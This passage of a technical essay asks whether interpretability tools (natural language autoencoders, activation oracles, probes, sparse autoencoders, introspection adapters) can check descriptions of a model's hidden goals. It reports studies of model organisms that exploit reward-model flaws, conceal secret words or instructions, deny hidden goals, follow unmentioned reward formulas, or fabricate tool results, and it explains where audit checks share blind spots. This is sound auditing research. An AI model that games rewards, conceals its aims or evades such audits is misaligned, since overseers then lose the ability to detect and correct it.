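Natural language autoencoders allow a more direct test, because the reconstructor turns text into an activation. A researcher can edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the target model with the difference between the two activations.

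In the mouse experiment mentioned earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on Claude Opus 4.6. In the description of the activation at the carrot couplet's line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor $R$ and steered with the difference at the line break only:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

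With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

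The words "mouse" and "house" were in the edited description, so the steering may simply have made those words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a short formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

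According to the descriptions, the model represented even numbers as being rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at a single token at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. Since the edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, this is better evidence that the descriptions referred to something that affects the choice.

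Both small changes to the prompt and numerical details of the computation could switch the model between odd and even answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

Vitenko's *VERS* (2026) describes a later experiment with a smaller model and more controls. Vitenko trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B, a model that often interrupts its reasoning with "Wait" and checks its work. At a paragraph break, the last part of a description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that part with a prediction of either doubt or a continued solution, steered the model once with the difference, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

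| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had its predicted effect where the behavior could still change in that direction, and the random vector had little effect. The added vector was only a quarter as long as the activation. At larger strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show that an edit's effect depended on its meaning.

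### Does a successful edit confirm the description?

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into an *identifying* clause, which picks out the activation, and a *characterizing* clause, which describes what the activation does. They argue that reconstruction can reward the first without checking the second. They accept that edited descriptions can change behaviour, but they draw a weaker conclusion from the reward experiment than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if a prompt included the statement that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the experiment connects an internal state to the choice but doesn't establish whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer.

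The edit might have worked even if the original description had been a guess, because the reconstructor can turn "even is penalized" into a useful direction whether or not the verbalizer read "even is rewarded" from the activation. One control would be to write a description from the prompt alone, make the same edit and steer with the result. If that works equally well, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can produce directions that steer the model, but shows little about how well the verbalizer reads the model's activations. Vitenko acknowledges not testing whether generic handwritten text would have worked as well.

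A successful edit also tests only the clause that changed. One of Vitenko's descriptions was right that the model had just found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence the model never wrote. The edit replaced the last paragraph and left the false quotation in both versions. Averaging edits like this one over 35 places in a single solution still gave a direction that shortened the model's answers to school maths problems by 45.8%, with a small loss of accuracy.

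Šekrst and Geld therefore propose testing characterizing clauses one at a time. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the developer marks the clause as unverified. If it does, the developer steers the target with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, then compares the target's behaviour with what the clause predicts. They also suggest printing the two kinds of clause in separate fields, so readers can see which claims the reconstruction score supports.

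This procedure is sensible, but it may leave many clauses unverified. In Denamganaï's experiment, changing one claim moved the reconstruction by less than two degrees. Scaling up such a small difference until it affects the model would also scale up any noise in it. A clause can also be true without affecting the reconstruction, and this test can't verify such a clause.

### Why can a correct description fail, and a wrong one pass?

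A feature can respond to a concept without causing behaviour that expresses it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, which is high when the tokens that activate the feature are also the tokens it points to most directly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite the same work as finding that features with high input scores rarely have high output scores. A "deception" label may therefore still describe well what a feature detects, even if steering with that feature doesn't make the model deceive anyone.

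Removing one feature can also fail to reveal its effect if other features have the same function. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of their three features, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre remained intact. Placeholders appeared only when they suppressed all three together. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no placeholders.

Strong steering can make a wrong description look right. It can push the model into states that no ordinary text would produce, where the model's behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes steering as controlled damage to the model, but still useful for checking that a label isn't an accident of the dataset. Side effects are common even without obvious damage. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that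 steering with one feature can push outputs in different directions in different contexts and disturb unrelated behaviour.

Finally, different descriptions can predict the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the input and output labels for 100 features that had passed both of their tests. For 13, the two labels had no clear connection. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about experiments that steer a model towards or away from suspecting a test, since a feature for artificial-looking prompts might give the same results as a belief about being tested. Telling rival descriptions apart requires a situation where they predict different behaviour.

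### What would an intervention on a goal have to show?

Suppose a feature is described as representing the aim of pleasing whoever grades the model. If strengthening the feature makes the model write about graders and scores, that is poor evidence for the description, because strengthening a feature for the topic of grading would do the same. An aim should affect what the model chooses, including in replies that never mention a grader.

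Vitenko's results show that a change in a model's words can be a poor guide to the change in its behaviour. In a test on 150 questions, a direction made from edited descriptions and one made without the autoencoder each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, but the first shortened the model's median reasoning by 55% and the second by 27%. In another example, a ban on English doubt words led the model to do its checking in Chinese, so a developer who counted only English doubt words would have wrongly concluded that the checking had stopped.

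To test the supposed aim, a developer needs situations where pleasing the grader and helping the user call for different choices. In this invented example, the model starts out doing whatever the grader rewards. The table shows what each description predicts when the developer removes the feature:

| Situation | Aim of pleasing the grader | Topic of grading | Leaning towards even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
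| Grader rewards even numbers, user asks for an odd one | Switches to odd | No change | Switches to odd |
| Grader rewards odd numbers, user asks for an even one | Switches to even | No change | No change |
| Grader checks only whether the tests pass, user wants the bug fixed | Stops writing code that only passes the tests | No change | No change |
| No grader, user asks for any number | No change | No change | Fewer even numbers |

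The second and third situations can distinguish the aim from a leaning towards even numbers, but the first, which resembles the Opus 4.6 experiment, can't. Testing more rival explanations would require more situations. For example, a feature for obeying the system prompt would give the same results as the aim if the system prompt always described the grader.

The effect also has to be consistent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's effects are when researchers intervene on it in different contexts. If the feature is described as an aim, the effects should be similar in what the model's choices achieve. Pleasing a grader might require a longer essay in one task and a shorter one in another, so the average change in length could be zero even if the description is right. Strengthening the feature should also lead to the opposite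 choices from weakening it, and neither should have much effect in tasks where the grader and the user want the same thing.

Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are missing for hidden goals, because a production model has no planted goal to compare the description with. That seems too strong for steering, which needs a prediction about the model's choices, not a record of its true goal. But the developer still has to think of the right situations and the right rivals, and there is no prediction to test until someone writes a description that mentions the goal.

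## What does agreement between explanations, probes and dictionary labels show?

A steering test needs a prediction about the model's behaviour. A developer who can't make that prediction yet can still check whether methods that work in different ways find the same thing in the activations. Suppose a decoder describes an aim to please the grader, a probe for that aim gives a high score, and a dictionary feature with a matching label is active. The description looks more credible, but how much more depends on whether all three methods could be wrong for the same reason.

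### Agreeing about one concept and separating two

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, because they can't observe a trait like anxiety directly. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the idea to 56 AI benchmarks and describes the original as a fully crossed design, in which every method measures every concept. A matrix holds the correlation between each pair of measurements.

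Measures have *convergent validity* if different measures of the same concept are correlated, and *discriminant validity* if measures of different concepts are not. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses a matrix of such correlations to assess ways of scoring explanations. It recommends this approach for concepts that nobody can access directly, and a hidden aim is such a concept.

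Suppose a developer scores 200 transcripts for two concepts: whether the model is trying to please a grader, and whether it suspects a test. A probe, a dictionary feature and a decoder each give a score for both. This invented table shows how the grader scores correlate with all the others:

| Grader score from | Grader, probe | Grader, dictionary | Grader, decoder | Test, probe | Test, dictionary | Test, decoder |
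|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | – | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Dictionary | 0.70 | – | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Decoder | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

In the three grader columns, every pair of methods agrees fairly well, but the grader scores are just as strongly correlated with the scores for suspecting a test. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies this analysis to ergonomic ratings, lists the usual criteria. Two methods' scores for the same concept should correlate more strongly than two methods' scores for different concepts, and more strongly than one method's scores for different concepts. These invented scores fail the second criterion, because the probe's grader score has a correlation of 0.70 with the dictionary's grader score but 0.72 with the probe's own test score. All three methods might be responding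 to text that looks like an exam.

The comparison is fair only if the two concepts, being tested and being graded, don't always occur together. Tests usually have graders, so the developer needs some transcripts of each without the other, such as an ordinary task with a visible score and a staged emergency that nobody grades.

### What does each method need?

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to suspect that a concept is present before training one. A few examples may be enough, judging by the title of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). But a probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their nearly perfect probes in the secret-word game may have detected which copy of the model they were applied to, rather than its secret word.

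A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, but a concept has to be common enough in the training text to get its own feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on generic text for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited flaws in reward models. The autoencoder had features for some of the model's individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, reward-model flaws. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the documents about the fictitious Oxford study.

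A decoder can only describe concepts that it can put into words, but they don't have to be directions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that natural language autoencoders might find information that probes and sparse autoencoders miss. This flexibility also lets a decoder add its own inferences, which a simple linear method has much less capacity to do.

### Reading the disagreements

Because these requirements differ, a disagreement can be informative. The table lists the possible results for one concept and a likely reason for each.

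| Probe | Dictionary | Decoder | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The concept is present, or the methods share an error |
| Yes | No | Yes | The dictionary has no single feature for the concept |
| Yes | Yes | No | The decoder can't express the concept, or omits it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The probe's training examples were unlike this text |
| Yes | No | No | The probe is detecting something that accompanies the concept, or only the probe is sensitive enough |
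| No | Yes | No | The dictionary label is wrong or too broad |
| No | No | Yes | The decoder invented the claim, or the information isn't linear |
| No | No | No | The concept is absent, or all three methods miss it |

Two methods can disagree even when neither has failed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from a physics model that estimates the direction of particles. A linear probe could predict how large the model's error would be, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single dictionary feature passed the researchers' tests for the same property. When a property is spread over many features, a probe can easily predict it from the whole activation, while someone inspecting the features one at a time can miss it.

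Disagreement can also come from the measurements themselves. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared four measures of how far a model uses the same representations for different languages, and found that the measures disagreed across 21 models. The researchers suggest that this is because activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which affects some measures more than others. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and differences between tasks, only one of the four measures still predicted how well skills transferred between languages, so following the majority would have been a poor way to resolve the disagreement.

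### Do decoders agree with dictionary features?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether active dictionary features supported the claims in their autoencoders' descriptions. They generally found strong agreement, but the agreement was hard to measure because the claims were often more specific than the features. The same descriptions contained many false claims about the input text. Both results make sense if the features support a description's theme but don't test its details. A feature for Korean history would fit a description that names the wrong Korean king. A feature for grading would fit "the model wants to please its grader" and "the model has noticed that there is a grader" equally well.

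Dictionary labels can be accurate but too broad to identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 features across 18 layers had the label "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label would still leave about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely features.

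Shared labels are a problem when a developer wants to know what one feature contributes, because the experts' notes describe some of the "plural nouns" features as specific to algebra or scientific text. They aren't a problem if the question is only whether a model represents plural nouns at all, since any of the 101 features would show that. McCann suggests a test of discriminant validity for labels. For each feature, the tester finds other features that are active on similar text, then collects passages that activate the first feature but not one of the others, and passages that do the reverse. A judge who has only the label should be able to tell the two sets apart. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time.

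### A decoder that reads through a dictionary

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang and colleagues combine a dictionary and a decoder. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, which they call concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest without receiving the question. The decoder answers the question using only those 16. The encoder and decoder learn together by predicting how passages of web text continue. A separate process labels each concept from passages that activate it, so a developer can compare the decoder's answer with a short list of labels.

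Huang and colleagues compared the decoder's answers with concept labels on 50 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had refused, typically citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence that the model represents legal concerns, because the labels and the decoder's answers came from different processes.

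The evidence is less independent than that suggests. The labelling process was separate, but the decoder gets information about the activation only through the same concepts. If the encoder wrongly picks out a legal concept, the decoder's answer and the list of labels will both be wrong. The label is also very broad. It begins "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts" and also includes references to future events. To interpret the 48 cases, a developer would need to know how often this concept is active when the model answers harmless requests. Even if the model represents legal concerns, they might not be why it refuses.

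A second example in the same paper is more convincing. Llama often gets comparisons such as 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. When the decoder was asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had traced these mistakes to date-related neurons and corrected them by suppressing those neurons. That result came from intervening on the model, so it didn't depend on the encoder.

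### Comparing the methods directly

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared a dictionary, an activation oracle and a method of their own, called HARP, on Gemma-2-9B. HARP doesn't train anything on activations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives a target activation without its text and can search 26 million stored activations together with the passages they came from. It works as follows:

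1. Find the stored activations most similar to the target, and read their passages.
2. Guess what the passages have in common, such as music.
3. Average the matching activations to get a direction $u$ of length 1, which can also serve as a probe.
4. Remove that direction from the target activation, $a' = a - \langle a,u\rangle u$, and search again for the next concept.

HARP listed a passage's main concepts more completely than either of the other methods when given the passage's average activation. Between 24% and 31% of the concepts the oracle listed were near-duplicates, compared with roughly 10% or less for the other methods.

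The researchers also tested whether HARP and the oracle could tell if a given concept was present, and included texts on the same topic that avoided it, such as code that handles data but never mentions the JSON format. On these harder cases, HARP's AUROC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's. Each concept had only two to eight such texts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The concepts also came from dictionary labels, so the test couldn't include a concept the dictionary lacks.

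Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained methods don't yet reveal more than a search of their training data would. That is a strong conclusion to draw from tests mostly about topics, but it points to gaps in training data as a possible source of shared error. HARP did badly on summaries of US bills until the researchers added legal documents to its database. If a dictionary and a decoder were trained on text with the same gap, both could miss a concept, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the concept was absent.

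### Training the target so that a probe can check it

A probe can check a decoder's claims only if the activation stores the relevant content in a form the probe can read. Dingeto arranges this with the method described earlier, which he calls RECAP. The errors of simple classifiers that read chosen content from the activation $h$ count against the target during training:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y).$$

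Here $\theta$ is the target's weights and $\phi$ is the classifiers' weights. The first term is the target's ordinary error in predicting text, the second is the classifiers' error in reading the chosen content $y$, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Afterwards, Dingeto trains a new probe instead of using the classifiers. Success by the classifiers would be weaker evidence because they and the target could have adapted to each other.

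In the small models trained on template stories, the new probe flagged a claim in the verbalizer's description if it confidently found something different in the activation. With ordinary training, the probe was confident enough to judge only 37% of the claims about content that came before the activation. It flagged 27 of the 733 false claims and no true ones. With RECAP, it could judge all 1,200 claims about earlier content, and none of them was false.

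The earlier figures for ranking true claims above false ones (96% with RECAP and 82% without) come from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. The new probe also caught 93% of the false claims about whether a word had appeared, and 87% of its flags were correct. The extra training had no clear effect on the model's ability to predict text. The verbalizer improved much less than the probe. Only 44% of the words it stated were true, up from 6%.

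Dingeto also tested the probe on deliberately deceptive descriptions, replacing true words with whichever false words did the least damage to the reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the penalty that random false words would have caused, so the reconstruction score was nearly useless for detecting the false words. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Without RECAP, a probe did no better than chance. The edits changed only the description, so these results don't cover a target that learns to alter its activations.

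Someone still has to choose the content in advance, and the probe did no better than one on an ordinary model for words outside the list. Most of the benefit also disappears after only 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. Dingeto found that content can be readable without affecting what the model does.

### When agreement is built in

Dingeto's probe is useful because it learned from facts about the text, not from the verbalizer's descriptions. Other pairs of methods are much less independent. Meng and colleagues trained an explainer on dictionary labels, and it learned to match about half of the labels of new features. A developer who treated a match as a second opinion on whether a label is correct would be counting the same evidence twice. A persistent disagreement, like the one over the feature for "forever", is more interesting because training pushed the explainer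 towards the labels.

Less obvious links can have the same effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that starting their autoencoders from Claude's guesses inevitably introduces unknown biases, and that they did not study these carefully. If Claude also writes the dictionary labels and the probe's training labels, the same misunderstanding could appear in the explanations, the dictionary and the probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* includes a type of probe that uses only selected dictionary features, which would share any gap in the dictionary. A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together can agree by using a private code. Even methods with nothing else in common will all fail to detect a model's aim if the developer applies them to a layer that doesn't contain it or uses prompts that never make it relevant.

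### How much are three passes worth?

Suppose a developer uses three checks for a hidden aim, and a model passes a check if it finds nothing. An aligned model passes each check 90% of the time, since there are some false alarms, and a misaligned model passes each 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of alignment after three passes is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.2^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.008} \approx 91.$$

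A developer who began with a 10% chance of misalignment would lower it to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a common cause that lets a misaligned model pass all three checks, such as prompts that never make the aim relevant. Otherwise its chances are the same as before. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.729}{0.1 + 0.9\times 0.008} = \frac{0.729}{0.1072} \approx 7,$$

and the chance of misalignment falls only to about 1.6%. More checks with the same weakness don't help much:

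| Checks passed | Ratio with independent errors | Ratio with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 91 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 410 | 6.5 |

With the common cause, passing four checks is slightly weaker evidence than passing three, because each extra check gives an aligned model another chance of a false alarm without making the common cause less likely. If the chance of a common cause is 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10, even if aligned models always pass. Reducing that chance to 1% would raise the ratio for three checks to about 41. A developer may gain more by changing the prompts, the layer or the source of the labels than by adding another decoder.

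The developer can look for a common cause by running all three checks on models with planted aims. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in a hundred of these models would pass all three. But confirming such a low rate takes many models. If none of 30 planted models passed all three, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

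## Does accuracy on harmless features carry over to goals?

Decoders learn from questions about sentiment, verb tense and neighbouring words, and researchers mostly score them on topics and on features like "city names". A developer who then asks a decoder about a model's aims is assuming that accuracy on these subjects carries over to aims. That assumption needs testing, and a developer can test it on a *model organism*, which is a model with a planted aim, by comparing the decoder's explanation with that aim.

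### Reasons for and against

A model that aims to please graders presumably represents graders, and it may do so with the same directions it uses when reading about graders in a text. If so, a decoder that can read those directions in one setting might also read them in the other. Training the decoder on varied data should also help, because no single trick works for every kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on progressively more kinds of data, and the full mixture gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

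Accuracy on features such as city names may not carry over to goals, which are more abstract. A goal might slightly affect every word or matter only when the model makes a choice, and its effect might be spread over several layers. Training data rarely describe a model's goals, except as instructions in a prompt. The model may also have learned not to mention its goal, whereas models aren't trained to avoid mentioning cities.

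Bazzani and Mossing found that whether their autoencoder's descriptions reveal a secret can depend on which layer and token are described. They tested it on copies of Qwen3-8B that each hide a word. For six of the copies, descriptions of early-layer activations revealed the word more reliably than descriptions of layer 24, the layer the autoencoder was trained on. The word also appeared far more often in descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply than from anywhere else.

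In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen made up a result without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from any part of the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication, with phrases like "mock license records". Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of text therefore made fabrications easier to find but secret words harder to find. A developer looking for an unknown goal doesn't know whether it would resemble a fabrication or a secret word in this respect.

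### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on three kinds of secret. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B played the secret-word game. Other versions had learned to assume the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. Versions of Llama-3.3-70B followed an extra instruction without revealing it. The instruction was written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

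The researchers demanded the secret from the target model, which didn't reveal it, and then gave its activations to the oracle with a direct question. The oracle's answers were correct 21% of the time for the secret word, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and 59% of the time for the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. The oracle also beat the earlier methods on gender. But on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that ignored the activations did better than the oracle.

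This is evidence of transfer, because the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But these secrets are close to the training data. The hidden instruction is in the prompt, like the instructions in the training examples, and a secret word is more like a topic than an aim. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions came within the margin of error of the best earlier interpretability methods on all three kinds of secret.

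The scores also depend on how researchers plant the secret. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the word and gender models. Bersia and Gaintseva's best oracle reached 94% on copies of Qwen3-8B trained only on the word game. The two experiments also used different models, words and activations, so the chat data may explain only part of the gap. Neither figure shows how often an oracle would recognise a goal.

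*Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closer to the question about goals by examining models that have a hidden goal and deny it. An activation oracle for Qwen3.6-27B answered a forced-choice question about the activations behind each denial. Its answers separated these lies from honest answers about goals the models didn't have, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00. However, someone first has to ask the model about the right goal, and choosing between two answers is much easier than describing an unknown goal.

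### Does a decoder find more than the topic?

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They trained each of the six resulting models on half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. They then asked each fine-tuned model and its original for something harmless, a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations on the first ten tokens. An AI agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about.

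A grader's scores for the guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as for a specialised earlier method. A score of 2 means that the agent named roughly the right topic, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that higher scores may have been out of reach, because only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic. But a guess could also score higher by identifying that something was wrong with the fine-tuning on that topic, where the models did still give bad advice. The oracle may have missed this harm because it is a decoder trained largely on topics.

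*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports more mixed results, using the same grading scale on three harmful versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The Activation Difference Lens in the table is the specialised method. It steers the model with the activation difference and also has an untrained copy describe that difference. The agent in the last column could only chat with the models.

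| Harmful advice | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The oracle's score for finance shows that a decoder can lead an agent to recognise that fine-tuning was unsafe. For medicine, an oracle trained in the same way identified only the topic. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to start with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and to mention the harmful subject only in passing. The agent then treated the genre as the main finding.

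The researchers also used autoencoders on the difference between an original model and a version that hides a word. Across four models and twenty words, most of the secret words appeared in the descriptions at some position, even though the prompts were unrelated to them. The best positions often came before the user's message, so the word could be read regardless of what the user asked. Other models' secret words rarely appeared, except for "book" and "song", which came up for nearly every model. Finding "book" in the descriptions for the model that hides it is therefore weak evidence that the method detected the secret.

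Positions that revealed the word usually didn't reveal that the model was concealing something. The researchers suggest that a short description has room for only the dominant concept. They then gave the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B extra training with a bonus for naming the word, which is easy to check. On words it hadn't trained on, the share of descriptions that named the right one rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. But mentions of hints, secrets and other signs of concealment, the behaviour an auditor would care about, fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

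### Finding the aim behind the habits

Marks and colleagues built the best-known test for a concealed aim in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it to evaluate their autoencoder. The target model is the dishonest Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier sections. Its training documents listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them.

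Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to carry out the audit because it had no information about the original experiment. It could always talk to the target, and in some runs it could also use the autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. An audit succeeded if the report established that the target knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

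Agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the reply, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. Agents that could search all the training data also did better with the autoencoder. But when agents could search only the early training text, which contained the planted documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help.

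The earlier grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so the researchers extended them and tuned the new rules to match their own judgement of 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, since an agent without training data can only offer evidence from inside the model, but it means the success rate depends partly on what the researchers counted as proof.

This is the strongest positive result on a planted aim, though the aim may have been unusually easy to describe. The target was trained on documents that explained reward-model flaws in plain English, so it already had a phrase for the idea behind its habits. A model that learned to please graders from rewards alone might have no such phrase. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from the autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the idea connecting the habits.

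### Training a model to report what it learned

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and another approach trains the model to describe the change itself. Goel, Kim, Shavit and Wang introduced a method of this kind in 2025, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It trains a small set of added weights, or adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model say how its behaviour changed. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, write that the original method worked for narrow, known behaviours but didn't generalise to other kinds. Their larger version works as follows:

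1. Fine-tune many copies of a model $M$, each with a different known behaviour. Call the change to copy $i$ $\Delta_i$.
2. Write questions $x$ about unusual behaviour, and answers $y$ in which the copy describes its own.
3. Train one adapter $A$ on all the copies together, so that each copy becomes more likely to give its correct answer.
4. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.
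5. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it the same kind of question.

The third step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ means adding a set of weight changes to the model. Here the training answers really are about planted behaviour, which is much closer to an aim than a film review is. The main adapter learned from about 600 copies of Llama-3.3-70B.

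Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours, such as covert loyalty to a country, and were trained not to confess to them. An AI agent using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the best alternative tool and 44% using the best alternative that reads a model's internals.

A smaller experiment on Qwen3-14B measured transfer more directly. When training covered seven categories of behaviour instead of one, accuracy on new behaviours within the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. A developer who looked only at the first test would badly overestimate how well the adapter works on unfamiliar behaviours.

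The adapter also had trouble revealing the aim behind a set of habits. On a Llama copy of the model that exploits reward models, the target's answers revealed 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but they never mentioned the aim of scoring well with a reward model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder, by contrast, helped agents find the idea connecting the habits but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. An explainer's accuracy on individual behaviours can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will reveal the aim behind them.

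The adapter's reports also depend on its training examples. When the training set included models with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, reports of harmful traits in AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harm. A decoder trained almost entirely on harmless subjects might have a similar bias. When a model has none of the trained behaviours, the adapter tends to make the opposite mistake and report one from its training set.

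Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reduced such errors by training a separate adapter for each model under study, using the data that had fine-tuned it. Their adapters detected all seven planted behaviours and invented behaviours about half as often as the earlier kind of adapter. In one case, an adapter detected broad misalignment that the data alone would not have predicted. But the method needs the fine-tuning data, and an aim that arises over months of training can't be traced to a short dataset.

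### Can a good average hide the one failure that matters?

The strongest evidence against transfer is the blind spot Bersia and Gaintseva found in their word game. All the oracles had the same training questions and procedure, but accuracy fell from 94% for the original model's oracle to 71% for oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word, and to 35% for those trained on a copy hiding the same word.

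A more lenient score, which also accepts close associations such as "tree" for "leaf", shows the same pattern, at 99%, 86% and 51%. The oracles were often highly confident in a wrong word, so a developer who ignored low-confidence answers would still have been misled.

The oracle's internal activations show how the failure happens. When a copy hiding "leaf" gave hints, "leaf" typically ranked third among all possible output tokens in the original oracle, judging by a late layer, but 8,788th in the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy. Yet a probe on the same layer identified which of five words a copy was hiding 94.3% of the time in the original oracle and 93.0% of the time in the "leaf" oracle.

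An average score can hide this. Suppose a researcher tests one of these oracles on all five words. It scores 71% on four of them and 35% on the word hidden in its own training activations, so its average is

$$\frac{4\times 71\% + 35\%}{5} = 63.8\%.$$

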